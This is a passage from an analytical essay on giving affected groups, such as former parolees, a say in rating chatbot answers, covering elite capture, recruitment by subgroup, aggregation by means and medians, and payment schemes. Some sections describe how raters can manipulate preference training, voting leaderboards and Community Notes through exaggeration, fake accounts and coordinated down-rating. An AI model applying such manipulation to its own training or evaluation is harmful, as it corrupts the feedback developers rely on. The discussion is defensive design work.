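Philosopher Olúfẹ́mi O. Táíwò raises a more general problem in his essay *Being-in-the-Room Privilege* (2020) and his book *Elite Capture* (2022). Development researchers use the term "elite capture" for cases where the better-off members of a community take control of aid meant for everyone in it. Táíwò applies the idea to the advice to listen to the most affected. He argues that, in practice, people follow this advice by deferring to whoever in the room belongs to the right group. But schools, employers, borders and prisons strongly influence who gets into the room, and the people who do are rarely typical of their group. He includes himself among them, as a professor from a Nigerian American family with educational advantages that many Black Americans lack.

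Táíwò accepts the central ideas of standpoint theory but objects to deference as a way of applying them. When people in a room defer to one member of a group, everyone there can feel that they have consulted the group, even though nearly all its members are absent. He also doubts that suffering reliably teaches people anything, and writes that "oppression is not a prep school". He would rather build institutions that change what happens to people, and gives the example of residents of Flint, Michigan, who worked with scientists to show that their water contained lead.

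A panel can reach the opposite verdict from the group it is drawn from if some members are more likely to join than others. Imagine a city with 1,000 former parolees, 100 of whom have degrees and steady jobs. If 30% of those 100 object to a chatbot's answer, and 70% of the other 900 do, then 66% of the whole group objects. But if the graduates are ten times as likely to join the panel, they will fill just over half of it, and only 49% of the panel will object. A developer who records education can correct for this, as pollsters do, but only if some of the parolees without these advantages joined.

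One reply to Táíwò is that the alternative is often to have no members of the group in the room. The raters of reclaimed slurs were hardly typical, but they noticed errors that an automatic filter made. One post said that smoking twenty cigarettes at once was insanity, using the British word for cigarettes that is also an anti-gay slur. Perspective API, the toxicity-scoring tool, gave the post a score from 0 to 1 for attacking a group, and that score was 0.70 higher than the share of raters who would have reported the post.

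Another reply is that some members are useful because they are unusual. The AIDS activists who taught themselves trial design were not typical patients, and typical patients would have found it harder to argue with statisticians. This reply works well enough for the knowledge reason but does little for the entitlement reason, because a patient whom nobody asked has still had no say. In *Should Blacks Represent Blacks and Women Represent Women?* (1999), the political theorist Jane Mansbridge defended having members of disadvantaged groups represent those groups, and argued that a group needs several representatives, partly because its members differ. That answers Táíwò only if the representatives don't all come from the same part of the group.

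### Recruiting by subgroup

A developer could therefore divide former parolees by age, offence, county or type of supervision and recruit from each subgroup. This makes it harder for one part of the group to speak for the rest and can reveal that people disagree because their circumstances differ.

But smaller groups don't necessarily agree more. In *Rater Cohesion and Quality from a Vicarious Perspective*, Pandita, Weerasooriya and colleagues (2024) examined how offensive raters found comments on American news videos. They calculated alpha for Democrats, Republicans and independents, and then for the men and women in each group. Only two of the six smaller groups agreed more than the political group they came from. Republican women agreed more than Republicans overall (0.170 against 0.139), but Republican men agreed less (0.108). Democratic men also agreed more than Democrats overall about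 the news comments, but much less about a second set of comments from social media.

The researchers also examined how well raters predicted the answers of a political group they didn't belong to. Independents' predictions for Republicans matched Republicans' own ratings at 0.163 on a measure similar to alpha, slightly above the 0.139 at which Republicans agreed with each other. All these figures are low. But when a group's members hardly agree, a well-informed outsider may predict one member's views at least as well as another member would.

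Recruiting by subgroup also uses up raters quickly. Four yes-or-no characteristics produce 16 subgroups, and recruiting ten people for each would take 160 former parolees, nearly half of the roughly 340 who might be on Prolific in the United States. Smaller subgroups make individuals easier to identify. A developer should probably divide the group only by characteristics it has a specific reason to expect will make a difference, such as who employs the therapist.

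### Discussing and rating again

Raters can also talk through their disagreements before rating more examples. In *From Granular Grief to Binary Belief* (Rizvi, Morales-Flores and colleagues, 2025), six people did this while labelling sentences about autism. Four of the six were neurodivergent, and an autistic researcher led the study. After each round, the group discussed the sentences they had disagreed on most, then labelled new ones. Agreement rose from −0.3 in the first round to 0.2 in the second, and eventually reached a level the researchers call moderate.

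The labels and definitions also changed between rounds, so the study can't show how much of the rise in agreement came from discussion. In the first round, raters had to separate explicit from implicit ableism. Later rounds added a label for unrelated sentences, tried separate labels for ableist and anti-autistic speech, and finally dropped most of these distinctions. Raters also got revised definitions and a shared glossary. The researchers converted all the labels to yes or no before comparing agreement, which removes only part of the problem.

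Some of the increase in agreement may have come from social pressure. In a group, raters felt less confident about calling a sentence "not ableist". Working alone, half of them had marked certain sentences as ableist but not anti-autistic, but the group labeled all of those sentences explicitly anti-autistic. The raters may have learned from each other, or they may have been trying not to look insensitive. One discussion persuaded them that a passage describing autistic children's responses as "atypical" was explicitly ableist, because the word treats non-autistic people as the norm. Higher agreement doesn't establish whether that is an insight or a convention of this group.

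Once raters discuss their ratings, the ratings are no longer independent, and quiet members may give way. In a preprint of the study, Rizvi and colleagues warn that if most raters aren't autistic, deciding by majority will favour non-autistic views. They also worry that the simplified labels will hide some real abuse in the dataset if raters mark every sentence that needs more context as "not anti-autistic".

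A developer can keep most of the benefit by collecting private ratings before and after the discussion and storing both. A second group that rates twice without talking would show how much people change their ratings anyway. Agreement shouldn't always be the goal. When Munir and colleagues had raters think about their own lives, agreement fell, and some of the new disagreement may have been worth knowing about.

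In the study, choosing the more ableist of two sentences also took twice as long and produced the lowest agreement between pairs of raters. This is a concern for preference training, which relies on comparisons.

### Publishing the split or letting people choose

A developer could publish the disagreement as it is, reporting, for example, that six former parolees objected and four didn't. This discards nothing, and a divided panel can still serve as a check on a system. Chance and colleagues compared the share of raters who would report each post with Perspective API's score. Although the raters disagreed about individual posts, the average gap for the anti-Black slur was much smaller when they assumed that the writer wasn't Black (0.14) than when they assumed that the writer was (0.42).

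Publishing the split doesn't settle what the chatbot should tell the man who asks about his therapist. The chatbot could say that former parolees disagree and give both sides' reasons. That would help someone with time to think, but perhaps not someone who is frightened and has an appointment in an hour.

Some platforms avoid a single verdict by letting users set how much toxic language they see. Chance and colleagues point out that this shifts moderation from the platform to its users, and may let through material that breaks the law or a community's rules. Settings can also be too crude to reflect the disagreement. In an earlier study they cite, a participant objected to a switch for the anti-Black slur because it would also hide posts by Black people who use the word among themselves. A setting also affects only what its user sees, so if a woman filters out insults about herself, other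 people can still read them.

Choice works best when the affected person makes it, but in the cochlear implant dispute, parents chose for their children. If a community chooses for its members, the same problem returns on a smaller scale. An LGBTQ organisation that voted to allow the anti-gay slur would have overruled any trans members who thought the word wasn't theirs to reclaim. Group-aware consensus would protect those members only if there were enough of them to form a cluster.

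### Siding with the worst-off

The developer could instead side with whichever members would be worst off if the decision went against them. The philosopher John Rawls made the position of the worst-off central to his theory of justice, although he was writing about the basic structure of a society. Under this rule, a 6–4 split among former parolees doesn't matter much. If the objectors risk prison and the others risk only a slightly colder answer, the chatbot should include the warning, even if only two of the ten object.

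The rule doesn't weigh how many people a choice helps against how many it harms. If a warning kept one man in a thousand out of prison but led fifty to abandon therapy that was helping them, the rule would still favour the warning, as long as prison was the worst outcome. Somebody also has to decide who is worst off, and the group may disagree about that. A deaf child whose implant works poorly and who has never learned to sign is badly off, as is one who could have learned to speak but missed the best years for it.

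Táíwò's argument is especially strong here because the worst-off members of a group are the least likely to be on the panel. A man who went back to prison because of what he told his therapist can't log in to rate the answer, so someone else has to report what happened to him. The rule is easiest to defend when protecting the worst-off burdens the others only slightly, as a one-sentence warning might. It helps much less with cochlear implants, where either choice for a small child rules out something the child might later have wanted.

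## Guarding against strategic answers

A man on parole may think a chatbot's advice about therapy is fairly harmful but rate it as extremely harmful because he wants the developer to change it. The stake that entitles him to a say also gives him a motive to exaggerate, which a crowdworker who will never be on parole doesn't have. Giving his ratings extra weight makes the problem worse, because he then gains more by exaggerating.

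People may have a motive to answer strategically even if they don't fear harm. For example, a therapist whose clinic gets its patients from the parole department may want to keep warnings about such clinics out of the chatbot's answers. She would count as "affected" if the definition included everyone with a stake.

### Means and medians

Suppose five people score the answer for harm from 0 to 10. Four crowdworkers say 2, 3, 4 and 5. A former parolee, whose score counts three times, believes the answer deserves a 7. If he says so, the weighted mean is

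(2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 3 × 7) ÷ 7 = 5

If he says 10, the mean rises to about 6.3, which is closer to what he believes. The mean moves by the number of points he adds times his share of the total weight, here 3 × 3/7, or about 1.3. If he had a single vote, he would hold a fifth of the weight, and the same exaggeration would move the mean by 0.6.

With the weighted median, he gains nothing by misreporting his score. The weighted median is the middle score when each score is listed as many times as it counts. Here the list is 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 7, 7, so the median is 5, and it stays at 5 if he changes his 7 to a 10. He can move it only by reporting less than 5, which takes the result further from his own view. Conitzer and colleagues give a similar example, in which a rater who thinks an answer deserves a 3 gives it a 0 to drag down the average. They call the median *strategyproof*, which means that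 nobody can gain by misreporting their view, as long as each rater only wants the final score to be close to their own.

This works only if the developer fixes the weights beforehand. Suppose anyone who claims to have been on parole gets triple weight. If the crowdworker who said 2 makes the claim, the median falls from 5 to 4. If all four crowdworkers make it, everyone counts equally again and the median is also 4. If the crowdworkers are honest but the former parolee signs up twice under different names, the median rises to 7. A second account would help him more than exaggeration did under the mean.

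The median can also fail when the developer uses it to choose between answers. Suppose three people score two drafts for harm, and the developer adopts the one with the lower median. Two of them give draft A a 3 and a 6, and draft B a 5 and a 7. The third thinks A deserves a 4 and B a 3. If he says so, the medians are 4 and 5, and A wins. If he gives A a 10 instead, its median rises to 6, and B, the draft he prefers, wins.

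Conitzer and colleagues accept that people have less incentive to misreport when they don't know how others will vote or how the votes will be combined, but they warn that a developer often can't guarantee such ignorance. If the developer takes the mean of the scores, a former parolee knows enough to manipulate the result if he suspects that most people will give a lower score than he would.

With a yes-or-no question, a rater who thinks an answer is harmful can't exaggerate how harmful it is. But the responses also don't distinguish a slightly harmful answer from one that could send a man to prison. The median has the same problem to a lesser degree. Even if the former parolee sincerely believed the answer deserved a 10, the median would still be 5.

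### Telling exaggeration from strong feeling

A man whose therapist's report sent him back to prison may sincerely rate the chatbot's answer a 10. Another may think it deserves a 7 but give it a 10 anyway. A developer can't tell from the scores which man was sincere, and discounting all high scores from former parolees would discount the sincere rating too.

An experiment could estimate how much a group exaggerates. The developer would tell a random half of the former parolees that their scores will help decide whether the answer changes, and the other half that their scores are only for research, which would have to be true. If the first half averages 8.5 and the second 7, exaggeration may account for the difference. But people may also think harder when their answers matter, so the difference wouldn't prove exaggeration. The experiment also can't identify which individuals exaggerated.

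How the developer should respond to exaggeration depends on why it recruited the raters. If a rater was hired for their knowledge, inflated scores make them less useful, and the developer can reasonably stop asking them for scores. Removing a rater who is entitled to a say is harder to justify, so the developer should look for a method that rewards exaggeration less.

There seems to be no published case of affected raters exaggerating their scores to steer an AI system. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) states that annotators are strategic once they understand how their answers will be combined. That is a prudent assumption for designing a method, but it doesn't show how often people answer strategically.

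The closest AI examples concern public leaderboards, where visitors compare answers from anonymous models. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* estimates that roughly a thousand votes could change a model's ranking if the leaderboard lacked adequate defences, although the researchers tested this only on an offline copy. A forum user later claimed to have manipulated a live leaderboard to win bets on it, but its operator disputed the claim. The motive in that case was money rather than a stake in how the models behave.

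### Organised campaigns

A campaign can be honest. If a charity explains the danger of parole therapists to its members and they all then score the answer 9, they may simply agree with the charity, although their scores are no longer independent. Other campaigns invent supporters or use people's names without permission.

Public consultations provide better evidence of campaigns than AI projects do. In June 2025 the air-pollution regulator for the Los Angeles area voted 7 to 5 to reject rules meant to shift sales of home heaters from gas to electric. The Los Angeles Times' *Southern California air board rejected pollution rules after AI-generated flood of comments* (2026) reports that more than 20,000 comments against the rules came through CiviClick, an advocacy software company. The regulator's agenda items usually attract fewer than ten comments, and insiders told the newspaper that the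 comments had almost certainly influenced the decision.

In *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?*, an article for the news site Canary Media, Alison Takemura adds that the consultant behind the campaign is a partner in a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of the local gas utility. One email thanked the regulator's executive officer for opposing a rule his own agency had written. The regulator's staff contacted 172 people whose names appeared on comments. Of the five who replied, two had sent their letters and three knew nothing about them. Even if those five were a random sample, the share of all the named people who knew nothing about their letters could be anywhere from about 23% to 88%. The regulator calls the check inconclusive, and CiviClick denies using AI in this campaign.

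The regulator had estimated that the rules would save about 2,500 lives. Opponents also had something to lose, because gas heaters would probably have cost more. A count of emails can't show how many came from people who stood to gain or lose. According to Planning Magazine, the regulator is now considering a system that would verify that a human sent each comment. That would block comments from people invented by software, but it wouldn't show what the real commenters have at stake.

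A developer who recruits a panel of known people is less exposed to strategic answers, because strangers can't send in thousands of ratings. But members of a small panel can coordinate more easily. In the earlier panel of 100, ten former parolees each have a weight of 6, so together they hold 40% of the votes. If one of them adds three points to his score, the mean rises by 0.12, but if all ten agree to do so, it rises by 1.2.

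Requiring agreement between opposing groups doesn't necessarily prevent strategic answers. Community Notes, a system on the social network X, lets volunteers rate notes that correct misleading posts. It publishes a note only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, cite reports that some volunteers mark notes down for political reasons. They ran X's published algorithm on ratings from 10,750 simulated raters. When about 12% of the raters, acting independently, marked down every note they thought good enough to publish, the system published no helpful notes.

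The algorithm has a filter that removes raters who often disagree with its final decisions. In the simulation, the filter worked while bad raters were rare. Once they made up around 12% of raters, they had shifted the consensus so far that the filter no longer counted them as dissenters. Such a filter can also remove honest people. If ten former parolees sincerely object to answers that the other 90 raters accept, a filter based on agreement can't distinguish them from saboteurs. The simulation may also overstate the danger for better-designed systems, since this algorithm failed to publish more than 40% of helpful notes even when every rater was honest.

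### How one rater can distort preference training

In preference training, people usually choose between two answers, so nobody can write down a 10. They can still exaggerate by choosing more consistently than they really would. A common model assumes that a person who values two answers at *a* and *b* will choose the first with probability

eᵃ ÷ (eᵃ + eᵇ)

Suppose a man slightly prefers answers with a warning and would choose them 60% of the time if he answered honestly. The model would then infer a gap in value of about 0.4. If he instead chose them 99% of the time, the inferred gap would be about 4.6, more than eleven times as large.

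In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) examine what happens when raters answer strategically to influence the finished model. They assume that each rater values an answer by giving each of its features a positive or negative weight, and that the developer wants the model that raters value most on average.

One of their examples has two raters and two features. Suppose the features are warning and warmth, and a former parolee cares only about warning while a crowdworker cares only about warmth. Answer A has 0.5 of each. Answer B has 0.75 of warning and no warmth.

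| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Real value to the former parolee | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Real value to the crowdworker | 0.5 | 0 |
| Total if both are honest | 1 | 0.75 |
| Total if the former parolee pretends to dislike warmth | 0.5 | 0.75 |

If both raters answer honestly, training favours A. If the former parolee pretends to dislike warmth as much as he likes warnings, A appears to be worth nothing to him and training favours B instead. He gains 0.25, and the crowdworker loses 0.5.

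Kleine Buening and colleagues show that raters still have a motive to answer strategically when a training method is designed to protect whoever benefits least. A rater can pretend that an acceptable answer would leave him with nothing, and the method will then adjust in his favor.

In the worst case, a single strategic rater can ruin the result for everyone else. In the researchers' example, he claims to care enormously about a feature, such as bullet points, that nobody values, not even him. The method then picks an answer full of bullet points, with one phrase he likes slightly and nothing anyone else wants. The example is extreme because the honest raters in it care so mildly that their combined preferences barely match the largest claim one person can make. A developer could block this manipulation by scaling everyone's preferences to the same overall strength. That wouldn't stop the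 man who pretended to dislike warmth, and it would hide real differences in how much people have at stake.

### Why complete protection is costly

Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that, with *k* raters, any strategyproof method will in some cases achieve no more than about 1/*k* of the best possible total value. With ten raters, that is about a tenth.

The proof turns preference training into an election in which each possible answer is a candidate. Each rater's values match a ranking: 1 for the favourite, slightly less than 1 for the second choice, and almost 0 for the rest. If no rater can gain by lying to the training method, then no voter can gain by lying in the election.

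The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved independently in the 1970s, applies to elections in which at least three candidates can win and voters may rank them in any order. In these elections, the only strategyproof rule is a dictatorship, in which the same voter's favourite always wins.

Suppose one of ten raters is the dictator. The other nine rank his favourite answer last and his second choice first. His favourite has a total value of about 1, while his second choice is worth nearly 10. The method has to pick his favourite, so it gets about a tenth of the available value.

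A method could avoid dictatorship by always choosing between the same two answers, but sometimes everyone will find both almost worthless. Choosing the dictator at random doesn't help either. If ten raters have ten different favourites but share a second choice, whichever favourite wins is worth about 1 in total, while the second choice would have been worth nearly 10.

The theorem shows that a developer can't rule out a result this bad without assuming something about what raters want or what answers are possible, but it doesn't show that strategyproof methods usually do this badly.

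### A median for preference training

Kleine Buening and colleagues make such assumptions and propose a method based on the median. It first estimates how much each rater values each feature from that rater's choices, with a margin of error. It then takes the median across raters for each feature and picks the model that does best under the least favourable medians the margins of error allow.

The method assumes that raters' values add up across features, as in the example of warning and warmth, and that the developer can adjust every feature independently. Under these assumptions, only the direction of each median matters. If the median rater wants more warnings, the method supplies as many as possible, so raters gain nothing by claiming to want them ten times as much as they do.

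The method is only approximately strategyproof, because an error in estimating what raters want can change a median's direction and give someone a reason to lie. The limit on what a liar can gain shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons, so it halves if each rater makes four times as many. The comparisons must also cover the full range of models that could result. If no comparison involves a warning, for example, the raters' answers can't show which of them want one.

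The gap between the method's result and the best possible one also has a limit, which is roughly proportional to

√(*d* ÷ *k*) + *k* × √(*d* ÷ *n*)

where *d* is the number of features, *k* the number of raters and *n* the number of comparisons each rater makes. Adding raters reduces the first term but increases the second. To keep the second from growing when the number of raters doubles, each of them must make four times as many comparisons. That is a heavy demand on people who find the material distressing.

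Kleine Buening and colleagues prove their results but don't test them with real raters. The assumption about independent features also fits the parole example poorly, because a chatbot can hardly warn a man that his therapist may report him without making the answer less reassuring.

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) reaches a more optimistic conclusion about ordinary preference training. If raters can change which answer they choose but not how consistently they choose it, training approaches a strategyproof rule that settles each issue by a separate vote. Raters can still manipulate the result, but only slightly if they have clear preferences on every question the model will face. Exaggeration is therefore a problem mainly when honest raters would often be undecided.

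The median protects against exaggerated ratings, but it puts small groups with strong views at a disadvantage. Suppose two of ten raters are former parolees who value a warning at +8, and the other eight find it slightly annoying and value it at −1. The chatbot would include the warning if it followed the mean (+0.8) but not if it followed the median (−1). The median ignores how strongly the former parolees value the warning, even if their ratings are honest.

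A developer can partly solve this by setting weights that reflect people's stakes, instead of letting raters express those stakes through their scores. If each former parolee counts five times, the two of them hold 10 of the 18 votes, the median becomes +8, and the warning goes in. But they then decide the question alone, and a weight of 3 would have no effect.

### Payments, caps and checkable reports

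Other defences aim to reward honesty or make exaggeration less useful. They differ in how they affect honest people with unusual views.

| Defence | Effect on an honest minority |
|---|---|
| Removing raters who often disagree with the result | Excludes them |
| Paying for answers that match other people's | Pays them less |
| Paying for answers that are more common than people predicted | Pays them well if others underestimate how many they are |
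| Capping each person's weight | Doesn't depend on their views, but limits any extra weight |
| Asking for reports that someone can check | Helps them if their harm left evidence |

The simplest payment scheme, output agreement, pays people when their answers match. It is badly suited to affected raters, because a former parolee would earn the most by guessing what crowdworkers think.

Peer prediction is a subtler scheme that uses each person's answer to predict what someone else will say, and pays them according to how good the prediction is. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) explains it with academic reviewers. If a paper is good, a reviewer who likes it has some reason to expect that others will too. Honest answers pay best if the other reviewers are honest and everyone started with the same beliefs about how likely a paper is to be good.

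The Bayesian truth serum, which the psychologist Drazen Prelec published in 2004, asks people for their own answer and a prediction of how many others will give it. An answer scores higher if it turns out to be more common than people predicted. Suppose 35% of a panel call a chatbot's advice harmful, and the panel's average prediction was 20%. "Harmful" then scores ln(0.35 ÷ 0.20), or about 0.56, and "fine" scores ln(0.65 ÷ 0.80), or about −0.21. (Prelec's formula uses a geometric average of the predictions.) *Machine Truth Serum* (2019) applies the idea to machine learning and treats the answer that is more common than predicted as correct, even when only a minority gave it.

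This is much better for dissenters than paying for agreement, but it has weaknesses when the dissenters are an affected group. According to *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026), the advantage of honesty shrinks towards zero when people already know how common each answer is. If everyone knows that the ten former parolees on a panel of 100 will object and nobody else will, the predicted and actual rates of objection are both 10%, so objecting and not objecting both score zero. Honesty also may not be the best strategy in a group of three, which is a concern for small panels.

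Many of these schemes also assume that raters start with the same beliefs. *Peer Truth Serum* (2017) finds this assumption reasonable for tasks such as measuring conditions across a community. It is much less plausible for former parolees and crowdworkers, since the developer recruited the parolees for the different things they had learned through experience.

The most serious difficulty is that affected raters care about more than the payment. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026), which uses peer prediction to evaluate and train language models, proves that no participant can expect a higher score by lying if the others are honest. But that result concerns only the score, and a man who thinks the chatbot's advice could send him back to prison won't soften an overly harsh rating for a $2 bonus.

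*Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) proposes a reward closer to what the former parolee wants. The platform adjusts raters' weights over time so that honest ones gain influence or pay. But it still needs a way to recognise honesty, and if it relies on agreement with other raters, an honest former parolee who disagrees with them will steadily lose influence.

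Capping each rater's weight limits the effect of strategic answers without requiring anyone to judge honesty. If no rater can hold more than 5% of the total weight, a rater who adds three points to a score moves the mean by at most 0.15. A cap on individuals does little against a group that acts together, and a cap on all former parolees combined would also reduce the weight of the honest ones. Limiting how many raters come from any one organisation is more precise, because it makes coordination harder without reducing the influence of former parolees as a whole. This works only if the developer can find enough former parolees elsewhere.

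A developer can also ask raters about their experiences instead of asking for a score. For example, it could replace "How harmful is this answer from 0 to 10?" with "Has a therapist ever passed on something you said to your parole agent, and what happened next?" A former parolee can still lie, but he has to invent an event, and his account may conflict with the records or with what the clinic's other patients report. Even if the developer believes him, it investigates the clinic next, so an invented story can't change the answer by itself.

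A person reporting his experience can tell the truth selectively. He might describe the therapist who betrayed him and leave out the one who helped him stay sober, so the developer should ask about both helpful and harmful experiences. Checking his report may also require a name that he has good reason to withhold, and nobody can check a harm that left no record.
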